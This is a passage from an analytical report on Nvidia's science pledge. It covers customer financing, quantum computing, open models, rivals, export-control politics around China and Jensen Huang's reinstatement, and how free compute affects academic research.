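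The Federal Reserve described another kind of guarantee in its November 2026 financial stability report. GPU makers often promise lenders that chips held as collateral will keep a certain value, according to Fan Zhijing (樊志菁, 2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. If Nvidia guaranteed that a set of GPUs would be worth $40 million after three years and they sold for only $15 million, it would owe the lender $25 million, at a time when demand for its new chips was likely to be weak too. The Fed noted that these arrangements often come with equity stakes and create a circular pattern, and that the companies may be far more exposed to a downturn than the debt on their balance sheets suggests.

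Nvidia is one of the seven companies for which the Fed found more than $3 trillion in leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* that the Fed does not treat this sum as comparable with debt. But Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that such obligations can make a sell-off worse because investors don't know who would bear the losses.

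Nvidia rejected the criticism in a November 2025 note to Wall Street analysts, saying it did not rely on financing its customers to increase revenue. Huang told the broadcaster CNBC in October 2026 that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts". The figures partly support Nvidia's denial. The $58.1 billion it spent on shares in nine months is less than 28% of its revenue for just the last two quarters of that period, so most of its sales must have been paid for with other people's money. But that comparison leaves out the loans that Nvidia's equity and guarantees make possible, and nobody outside the company can say how many of those loans would have been made without that backing.

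Investors had become more cautious by then. In the week before Parekh wrote, shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds fell by 15% to 20%, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%. Firmus, an Australian company that Nvidia part-owns, dropped its plan to list on the stock market. When private money is this expensive, Nvidia's support matters more to the neoclouds, but it also costs Nvidia more to provide.

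Critics usually cite the precedent of Lucent, the American maker of telephone equipment. By 2000 it had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing, roughly a quarter of its annual sales, and many of those customers failed when the telecoms boom ended. Nvidia's guarantees are larger relative to its sales, but they are mostly not loans, and a company that earns $65 billion in a quarter can absorb far greater losses than Lucent could.

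Even if Nvidia spent the entire pledge on cloud providers, it would add only 0.6% to the $170 billion. The pledge makes little difference to this debate, and Nvidia hardly needs it to finance customers.

### Chips beside quantum computers

In quantum computing, Nvidia wants to sell the ordinary computers that quantum machines need for error correction. In the surface code, a widely studied method, one reliable unit of quantum information can take up hundreds of qubits. A moderate-sized version of the code makes 624 checks per round. If a round takes about a millionth of a second, as it does on some machines, each reliable unit produces 624 million results a second, and a computer with 1,000 such units would produce 78 gigabytes a second. If the processor that decodes these results to find errors can't keep up, a backlog builds and the quantum computer has to wait.

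Nvidia wants that processor to be a GPU running CUDA-Q, its software for programs that combine ordinary and quantum computing. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that its DGX B200 servers would connect to IBM's quantum computers, including those with Nighthawk, IBM's most powerful processor so far. The two companies are also working with Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, on a platform for designing future systems. Separately, Nvidia released a CUDA-Q algorithm that makes decoding up to 13,000 times faster in error-correction research.

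If researchers develop their decoders in CUDA-Q now, manufacturers may put GPUs next to their quantum processors later. Nvidia used the same strategy with CUDA, but here it has a chance to start before anyone else has set the standard. The strategy could also be cheap, because there are still few quantum researchers and they need little hardware.

The speed of Nvidia's GPUs in research does not guarantee that they will be used in finished quantum computers. A decoder in a working quantum computer must always answer within a very short time, and chips designed or configured for that one task can respond faster than a GPU. IBM reported in October 2025 that a key error-correction algorithm ran ten times faster than necessary on AMD's configurable chips. IBM is therefore working with both companies, and may use GPUs only for research and slower parts of the calculation.

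In September 2025 Nvidia's venture arm also invested in three companies that build quantum computers, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum, each of which uses a different kind of qubit. The stakes are partly a hedge in case quantum computers eventually take over some simulations of molecules and materials that now run on GPUs. Nvidia has not tied them to the pledge, and any profit is probably many years away.

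### Free models and paying customers

Nvidia gives scientists AI models as well as computing. In November 2026 it introduced Nemotron for Science, which combines an open model with instructions for adapting it to particular sciences. It includes LitmusBench, a dataset of nearly 50,000 chemistry questions, such as how well a molecule dissolves and how the human body processes it. Researchers can use the questions to test and train models.

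Free models can raise demand for the chips that run them. Nvidia promotes this one for machines ranging from its DGX Spark desktop computer to supercomputers. Argonne and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany are building it into their research agents, and the drug companies Lila Sciences, Terray Therapeutics and Therna are adapting it for their own work. A company that adapts a model has to train it further and then run it many times, so each of these companies could become a buyer of Nvidia's chips, if it isn't one already.

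Drug companies have shown that they will pay for Nvidia's technology. Eli Lilly bought a system with more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GPUs in 2025. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to invest up to $1 billion over five years in a joint laboratory. The science pledge covers the same amount and period, but Lilly shares the cost of the laboratory.

Nvidia could also learn from how scientists use its models. If Argonne's chemists find that an agent keeps misjudging which molecules dissolve, they can publish the failures or tell Nvidia, which can add similar questions to the next dataset. This feedback is hard to buy because few people can spot such mistakes. Nvidia can get it without taking anyone's data, and there is no sign that the company receives private measurements from Argonne or Jülich.

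Openness limits Nvidia's advantage, because a competitor can train its own model on LitmusBench and users can in principle run an open model on AMD's GPUs. In the same quarter, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open models and datasets. Completing the purchase would give Nvidia more influence over open models. Hugging Face could make Nvidia's chips the default choice on its site, but it could lose users quickly if it made rivals' chips harder to use.

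### Do AMD and Google cancel the advantage?

AMD has a stronger position in science than in commercial AI. In November 2025, the three fastest supercomputers on the Top500 ranking all belonged to DOE. None used Nvidia's GPUs; two used AMD's and one used Intel's. The following June, *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) put the two companies about level. One of AMD's strengths is 64-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia had given less space on its recent AI chips. Nvidia has since announced the Rubin HPC, a GPU designed for simulation, which suggests it takes the threat seriously.

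AMD pledged half as much as Nvidia at the October summit, although its data centre business was less than a tenth as large in 2025. If researchers used whichever chips they got free, the two pledges would shift users towards AMD. CUDA discourages switching, but less than it does when a group has to buy its chips. If a group gets $200,000 of computing on AMD's GPUs and has to spend $60,000 to move its program, the offer is still worth $140,000, and afterwards the program runs on both companies' chips. A free trial is about the best chance AMD has to persuade a university group to pay that initial cost.

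So Nvidia's pledge may be largely defensive. If AMD gave $500 million and Nvidia stayed out, some students would learn on AMD's GPUs, and some programs would stop depending on CUDA. That scenario is more relevant for judging how generous the pledge is than one in which no company gives anything. Nvidia may need to make the pledge even if it gains few new users from it.

Google competes differently, designing its own AI chips, called TPUs, and mostly renting them out through its cloud. For years it has given researchers free time on them, and its sister company DeepMind used them to train AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model that helped win a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold has also created some work for Nvidia's GPUs, because scientists elsewhere commonly run it on them. They can do so because DeepMind wrote it in JAX, a framework that works on both kinds of chip.

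Companies that offer finished AI models may eventually matter more than either rival's chips. A biologist who uses Google's Gemini over the internet has no reason to learn CUDA, and Google, which chooses the chips, favours its TPUs. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged support to the Genesis Mission, and both use large numbers of Nvidia's GPUs, so part of what they give away will run on hardware that Nvidia has already sold. But Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon, and can move work between them when prices change. If scientists do most of their computing through such models, Nvidia will have to win over a handful of very large buyers that can leave CUDA with little difficulty.

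## What does Nvidia gain politically?

Nvidia has gained public praise and keeps easy access to the president, but there is no sign so far that the pledge won it a particular government decision. Six weeks after the October summit, a new federal rule restricted who can use Nvidia's chips, and by early December Congress was close to adding more restrictions. It is still reasonable to suspect that Nvidia wanted favour in return, because the company needs a lot from the government and even a slightly better chance of getting it could be worth more than the pledge costs.

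### What Nvidia needs

The most valuable thing the government can give Nvidia is permission to sell to China. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to export the most powerful AI chips there. In April 2025 the government extended that requirement to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Huang later estimated that China would be a $50 billion market that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products.

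Tariffs matter to Nvidia because it imports most of what it sells in the United States. In August 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of about 100% on foreign chips, but promised to exempt companies that were building factories in the country or had committed to do so. After that, a promise to manufacture in America had direct commercial value, whether or not the factories were built.

On antitrust, Nvidia mostly needs the government not to act against it. Press reports in 2024 described a Justice Department inquiry into how the company treats customers who also buy from rivals, but the department does not seem to have brought a case. Nvidia also needs clearance for large acquisitions. Companies normally have to notify the authorities before completing a deal like its planned purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

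Power and permits matter to Nvidia because its customers can't use chips without electricity. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal reviews of data centres that need more than 100 megawatts. But states, local councils and utilities make many of the decisions that delay data centres, and faster permits help AMD's customers as much as Nvidia's.

### The government's share of China sales

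Nvidia announced on 14 July 2025 that officials had promised it licences for the H20. In August Trump confirmed that, in exchange for licences, Nvidia and AMD would each give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they covered. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

The deal's legal basis was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export licence applications. The deal also raised little money. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025, 15% of which is about $7.5 million.

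In December 2025 Trump offered to let Nvidia sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government got a larger cut, 25%. The H200 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, more than six times the H20's 148 trillion.

This time the administration found a way around the ban on export taxes. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China. The chips come from Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first, and Trump put a 25% tariff on such imports the day after the department announced the rule. Chips for American data centres are exempt from the tariff. The rule also limits Chinese customers to half as many chips as American customers buy.

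If Nvidia earns its average margin and pays the tariff on the full sale price, it keeps about $50 of gross profit on every $100 of H200 sales, instead of the usual $75. On every $4 billion of sales, the Treasury would collect $1 billion in cash, the same amount as the face value of the science pledge.

### Decisions for and against Nvidia

| Date | Decision | Effect on Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Government requires a licence for H20 exports to China | Against |
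| 13 May 2025 | Commerce Department drops a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries | For |
| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia says officials have promised H20 licences | For |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump orders faster permits for large data centres | For, indirectly |
| 11 August 2025 | Trump confirms the 15% share of H20 sales | Mixed |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill | For |
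| 8 December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales for a 25% share | Mostly for |
| December 2025 | Federal Trade Commission clears Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel | For |
| 13–14 January 2026 | Commerce Department sets the H200 conditions, and Trump imposes the tariff | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers move to add three chip measures to the next defence bill | Against |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence rule for remote use of chips takes effect | Against |
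| 3 December 2026 | Last key senator agrees to add the three measures | Against |

Nearly everything in Nvidia's favour came before the pledge. The move in Congress had started by July, so this timing doesn't mean the pledge did harm.

The rule of 19 November deals with a gap in the older controls, which covered shipments of chips but not remote use of them. A Chinese laboratory that couldn't import Nvidia's GPUs could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia can still sell to these data centres with a licence, but some of them will probably have to choose between Chinese customers and new American chips.

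The measures in Congress could last longer, because a later president cannot simply withdraw a law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in mid-July on the move to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers like to attach proposals to it that might fail on their own.

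The AI Overwatch Act is the most important of the three for Nvidia. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), it would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The government still allows H200 sales case by case but has not extended that policy to Blackwell, so the ban would cost Nvidia little at first. But it would stop Trump from offering Blackwell next, as he offered the H200 after the H20.

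The Chip Security Act would require some chips to carry technology that reveals their location. The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, which could help Nvidia slightly by slowing Chinese manufacturers that compete with it.

Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that by the end of September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Both companies made their science pledges about a week later. But the provisions survived, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach them to the bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

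Trump could veto it, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thinks he will have to sign because he wants the military spending. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI. He put the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%.

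The GAIN AI Act, proposed for the previous year's defence bill, would have made chip makers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia campaigned against it, Huang went to Washington to see Trump and senators, and Congress dropped it. Nvidia had made no billion-dollar pledge to science at the time. A year later, it is losing a bigger fight despite having made one.

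### The argument over China

Huang set out the company's position in written testimony to Scott's committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He argued that America benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that American customers should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers. He also wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

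The case for selling to China rests on the same switching costs that keep American researchers on CUDA. If Chinese programmers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei and other Chinese chip makers will find it harder to win them over. Programmers who can't get Nvidia's chips will have to write for Huawei's, and Huawei may later sell its chips and that software around the world.

Opponents reply that China's government wants to replace Nvidia anyway, as its resistance to the H20 suggests. In that case, Chinese laboratories would use American chips to catch up and then drop them. Nvidia's sales probably slow the switch to Chinese chips a little, but they certainly give Chinese developers more computing power, especially when the chip sold is six times as fast as the one it replaces.

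Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was much harsher, accusing Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and of lying to justify the sales, according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). She also blamed the government for letting him do it. In his opening statement, Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with sensitive technology without constant oversight, but he did not accuse Huang of lying.

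Huang conceded at the hearing that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced expanded export-control and national security programmes, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and software to help detect smuggled chips (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

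### What Nvidia has offered

Nvidia's largest offer is its $500 billion manufacturing commitment, which it announced on 14 April 2025, five days after the government restricted the H20. TSMC was to make the chips in Arizona, and Foxconn and Wistron were to build the servers in Texas. Trump welcomed the plan and promised Nvidia quick permits.

TSMC had begun making Blackwell chips in Arizona by October 2025, so the plan is much more than a gesture. But Nvidia also has its own reasons to depend less on Taiwan, which China claims and might blockade.

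Three months after the announcement, Nvidia got its H20 licences back. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the licences to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. The timing makes the licences look like an exchange for Nvidia's promise, which may have helped, but the trade deal is a good alternative explanation.

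In September 2025 Nvidia also agreed to buy $5 billion of shares in Intel, a few weeks after the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the struggling chip maker. Intel's share price jumped, which raised the value of the government's stake. Officials said they had not been involved in the deal. The investment was five times the size of the science pledge and did far more for the government's finances, though Nvidia got shares and a partner in processor design in return.

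Nvidia's spending on lobbying is small but has grown quickly. It reported spending $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and several million dollars in 2025. The 2026 total will not be available until companies file their fourth-quarter reports in January, and those reports would not include the science pledge.

Nvidia gave $1 million to Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. The Dominican Republic Post's *Trump gives top US science awards to Elon Musk* (2026), which reprints an Al Jazeera article, names Amazon and Meta among the other contributors. Nvidia also gave an undisclosed amount towards Trump's new White House ballroom.

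Access to Trump does not necessarily win Nvidia favourable policy. In April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, where seats reportedly cost $1 million. On 9 April the broadcaster NPR reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict exports of the H20 chip after the dinner. That same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip.

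### The National Medal of Science

Trump presented Huang with the National Medal of Science at the October summit, on the day Nvidia announced its pledge. Elon Musk, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and AMD chief executive Lisa Su also received the medal. The White House's *President Trump Presents National Medals of Science* (2026) covers the presentation, and PBS News' *Trump awards Elon Musk the National Medal of Science* (2026) names the same four recipients.

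The National Medal of Science is the country's highest scientific honour. Huang's citation credits him with turning the GPU into a general-purpose computing architecture (Constantin, 2026, *Trump gives Musk, Huang, Su and Brin the National Medal of Science*). That change had a huge effect on science. Ian Buck and other engineers did the technical work, and Huang funded it for years before it made much money. Su's citation is for processor designs that powered the first exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion operations a second.

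Past winners have mainly been academics and research scientists, so four technology executives at once is unusual. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who invented the integrated circuit at rival companies, also came from industry, but they received the medal for their own inventions. Huang's work is harder to separate from Nvidia's.

Critics saw the ceremony as another example of how close the technology industry has become to Trump. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the choices, saying the winners were "helping ensure America keeps leading the world in innovation", according to AFP's *Trump to give Elon Musk top US science medal* (2026).

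The medals don't match the pledges very well. Michael Dell of Dell Technologies and Satya Nadella of Microsoft received a separate medal for technology that day, bringing the number of winners to six. Nvidia, AMD and Google were among the eleven companies that had pledged support to the Genesis Mission Consortium, but Dell, Microsoft and Musk's companies were not. The leaders of the other eight companies that pledged received no medal, including the leaders of OpenAI, which pledged more than Google. Fame as a technology executive seems to explain the list better than support for the programme.

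The honours also did not protect the winners' companies. Hours before Nadella received his medal, the administration suspended Microsoft from the H-1B visa programme for skilled foreign workers over alleged fraud.

### Huang's resignation and return

Trump did far more for Huang in November. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence, and investigators were looking into whether chips Nvidia sold to Megaspeed had ended up in China. He denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe she was a spy.

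Nvidia's board at first refused Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO. Administration officials then spent a weekend working on his return and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Trump publicly called for his reinstatement on 22 November, and the board voted for it unanimously the next day, after Colette Kress had run the company for 11 days.

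Trump took the credit, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Huang later told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

The pledge probably does not explain this kind of help from a president, which few chief executives can expect. Trump and Huang already had a close personal relationship, and the administration had an obvious interest in the stability of one of the world's most valuable companies. Huang also visited the White House twice in September, before Nvidia had announced anything for science, to attend the state dinner for President Xi Jinping and the signing of the AI companies' safety accord.

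The episode also shows how much influence the government has over Nvidia. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. In the same statement, he told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). A chief executive who owes his job partly to the president may find it harder to oppose him later.

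Huang's return may have made things worse for Nvidia in Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the rush to reinstate Huang showed the "need for Congress to act". Steinhauser expected Trump to get Huang back in exchange for giving lawmakers more control over chips.

### Did the pledge buy favour?

The clearest evidence that the pledge bought a government decision would be a message or testimony in which someone linked the two. A sudden change of policy in Nvidia's favour after 8 October would also count, if officials had not already been planning it. So would better treatment for Nvidia than for similar companies that pledged less or nothing.

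No message of this kind has become public. The changes in chip policy since October have gone against Nvidia. On the third test, Nvidia does not appear to have received better treatment than AMD, which pledged half as much. The 15% deal covered both companies' chips, the January rule sets limits by performance rather than by company, and the measures in Congress would apply to both.

This is weaker evidence of innocence than it may seem. The scandal around Huang broke in early November, and Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted tougher laws on 10 November. Without the pledge, the new rules might have been stricter still. Congress also writes the defence bill, while the pledge went to a presidential programme, so the bill is poor evidence of whether Trump's officials were grateful. The Commerce Department's November rule is a better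 test, but the department may have settled most of it before October.

The pledge could pay for itself even if its political effect were too small to detect in a record of a dozen decisions. If Nvidia could sell $50 billion of H200s a year in China and keep half as gross profit, one year's full access would be worth $25 billion. The pledge will likely cost Nvidia $327 million to $626 million, so it would pay off if it raised the chance of that access by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The real market for H200s is probably smaller, because Chinese officials can turn the chips away. With sales of $10 billion a year and the same profit margin, the pledge would have to raise the chance by 6.5 to 12.5 points.

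There is much stronger evidence that political donations lead to access than that they change votes. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group revealed that the people attending were donors, they were three to four times as likely to meet a member of Congress or a senior aide. Huang already had plenty of access before October, so the pledge probably added little.

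Companies sometimes use charity for political ends. The economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and Francesco Trebbi found in 2020 that corporate foundations give more to charities in a politician's district when the politician joins a committee that matters to the company. They estimated that about 6% of American corporate giving is politically motivated in this way. Researchers could apply the same method to Nvidia's pledge once the company names the universities it supports. If the money goes disproportionately to the states of senators on the banking and armed services committees, the suspicion of a political motive will be much stronger.

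American bribery law also distinguishes access to officials from a specific favour given in return. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not, on its own, an "official act" under that law. A medal ceremony or a phone call from the president would probably not count as an official act, while granting an export licence would. The senators' published criticism of Huang does not appear to accuse Nvidia of trading the pledge for a licence.

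More evidence may come from the investigations into chip smuggling. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all records even tangentially related to his inquiry. His committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Lutnick's department issues the export licences, and *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents already show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. Senators could ask Lutnick whether anyone at Nvidia mentioned the pledge while those licence applications were pending.

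## What does public science gain, and what does it risk?

University researchers could gain computing time that many of them can't afford. Sensible rules could limit most of the gift's own risks, but a bigger danger is that free computing replaces federal grants, which also pay for people, instruments and data. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut a total of about $12 billion from three of the main science agencies, roughly 60 times the average annual value of Nvidia's pledge.

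### How much computing academics have

In 2024 the typical academic working on AI had about four GPUs to use at once, and 85% of those surveyed had no money for cloud computing, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Training the small language model described earlier, which has 7 billion weights, would take about 20 months on four GPUs. Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in 2024 with 100,000 GPUs, which could train the same model in 35 minutes if they could share the work perfectly.

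Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university. The computing used to train such models has doubled about every five months. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold over the five years of the pledge, so a gift of fixed size can't keep universities at the frontier.

Much good research doesn't need large-scale computing. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, looked at about 6,500 papers on large AI models from 2022 to 2024. Academics led 4,851 of them and company researchers led 1,425. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, although a few huge projects raised the average to 46.

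That median may partly reflect the shortage, since researchers tend to plan projects around the GPUs they can get. It may also be too low, because only about 17% of the papers gave a number of GPUs, and when the team asked authors, 46% of those it could check had used more than they reported.

It is less clear how much research improves with more computing power. Hao, Huang and colleagues found that papers from groups with more of it received more citations, but such groups also tend to have famous names and good connections. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading conference papers on language processing, reached the conclusion stated in its title.

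The shortage is also uneven. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the time on national computing resources open to everyone between 2014 and 2023. Among those universities, the ones in states that traditionally win little federal research money spent a median of $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal 2024, compared with $14.9 million in other states. If Nvidia mostly supports universities it already works with, the pledge will widen this gap.

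### What the NAIRR pilot delivered

The closest precedent for the pledge is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, to which Nvidia contributed $30 million in technology. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the pilot, had planned to end it in January 2026, according to GovExec (2026), but is now making it permanent.

The pilot has grown steadily. In March 2026, NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counted more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Nvidia counted over 700 projects in June, and NSF counted over 800 in September.

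It is very unlikely that all 700 projects ran on Nvidia's machines, although the company described the programme as "powered by NVIDIA AI infrastructure". Nvidia's allocations gave researchers at least four of its eight-GPU DGX nodes for at least a month. Its list price in 2023 was $36,999 per node per month, so the smallest allocation was worth about $148,000, and $30 million would have paid for about 200 of them.

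Public machines did much of the computing. The first 35 projects all ran on them, 27 on systems funded by NSF and eight on DOE systems. DOE announced the awards in *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Still, Nvidia's smallest allocation, 32 GPUs, was a big improvement for the groups that got one, because 32 GPUs can do in one month what a typical academic's four GPUs do in eight months.

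Demand for the pilot's resources exceeded supply from the start. Reviewers approved of 50 projects in the first round, but the pilot could support only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. The other 15 had to wait or go without. More recent figures on rejected proposals are hard to find.

Some of the results are impressive. Researchers at Boston University built BEACON, a system that collects early signs of disease outbreaks and drafts reports on them. The director of the institute behind it told Nvidia that a report used to take experts several hours and now takes about two minutes. Another group, Polymathic AI, trained Walrus, a model of how fluids and similar materials behave, and released the model, code and data for anyone to use.

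A University of Michigan team developed MIST, a family of models that predict molecular properties, partly on a 40-GPU Nvidia cluster it got through the pilot. The team also used 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a DOE supercomputer at Argonne. The 40-GPU cluster would need almost seven months to supply that many hours, so the government probably provided a large part of the computing for one of Nvidia's showcase projects.

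These accounts are probably accurate about what the teams built, but they are weak evidence of what the pilot achieved overall. NSF and Nvidia both paid for the pilot and chose which projects to describe, and neither compares the teams with similar groups that got no support from it. Nvidia also gives no error rate for the two-minute reports, and an expert may need much longer to check a report than BEACON takes to write it.

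NSF could do much better with data it already has. In each round, it could compare the proposals that just made the cut with those of almost the same quality that just missed it. Following both groups' papers, software and later grants for a few years would let NSF estimate how much the computing itself contributed. Fifty projects are too few for this, but several hundred might be enough. The same method would work for Nvidia's pledge if the company or its partners keep records of applicants they turn down.

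### Does AI speed up research?

AI clearly speeds up research in some fields. By 2022, biologists had measured nearly 200,000 protein structures over about half a century. That year, DeepMind used its AlphaFold model to release predictions for more than 200 million. Scientists still have to test the predictions that matter to them, but they can start with a good guess instead of months of laboratory work.

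The effect on science as a whole is much harder to measure. The largest attempt is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a *Nature* study by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024; a different Hao from the one cited earlier). They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. It identified 310,957 (0.75%) of the 41.3 million papers they collected from six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025.

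Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, 1.37 years less than the others.

AI may not have caused all of this. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may be more likely to try new tools, and they would publish more even without them. The gap remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out. The team acknowledges in the paper's discussion section that the study cannot fully establish cause and effect.

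The classifier also makes mistakes. It did well when experts checked it on 1,320 papers, but AI papers are so rare in the full set that even small error rates matter. If it mislabeled one ordinary paper in 400 as AI, about 100,000 of the 310,957 papers it identified would not be AI papers. But random errors make the two groups look more alike, so they can't explain the large difference between them.

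Better-designed studies are scarce, and one of the most widely reported has been discredited. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they got an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data.

The *Nature* study's second, less welcome finding is that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. The researchers represented each paper as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less. They also led to less discussion, since papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

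The main reason seems to be the availability of data. AI spread fastest in topics with plenty of data, while funding priorities had almost no relationship with where it spread. Young scientists who want quick results have good reason to work on those topics, but if thousands do, fewer people study questions for which nobody has collected data yet.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Less than 1% of papers use AI, so the overall effect must have been tiny so far. It could grow a lot as government programmes such as the Genesis Mission push scientists towards AI. But most of the data come from before 2023, and current AI agents can gather data as well as analyse them if they have a laboratory to control. Nobody knows yet whether these agents will narrow research in the same way.

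### Credits can't hire anyone

Compute credits can't pay the people who write the programs and check whether the results make sense. In the survey by Hao, Huang and colleagues, a median project involved four people and lasted 123 days. If each person costs $80,000 a year and spends half their time on the project, their work would cost about $54,000. Running four GPUs for the whole period, at $3 an hour each, would cost about $35,000. Free computing would therefore cover about 40% of the total, and the group would still need a grant for the rest.

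Time limits are a problem too. A one-month allocation covers only a quarter of a 123-day project, and a student who finds a bug in the fifth week may be unable to repeat the experiment. Nvidia could fix this cheaply by letting groups spread their hours over a year.

The usual reply is that companies and agencies can each pay for what they are good at providing. This works well for groups that already have grants. Nvidia's engineers also helped NAIRR researchers get started, which saved time for groups without technical staff. But each lost grant leaves fewer people to use the free computers. According to Allen and Taufer, NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

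A longer-term risk is that fewer young scientists will be trained. Hao, Xu and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. Perhaps AI does some of the work that students used to do, or perhaps small teams are more likely to use it. If the first explanation is right, subsidising computing and cutting grants would each reduce the number of young scientists. The $100 million Genesis Mission Fellowship for doctoral students would offset some of that reduction.

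### Problems that suit the chips

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks lost out for decades. Researchers had many of the main ideas by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for them. In 2012 a team at Google needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, researchers at Stanford trained one of the same size on three machines with GPUs.

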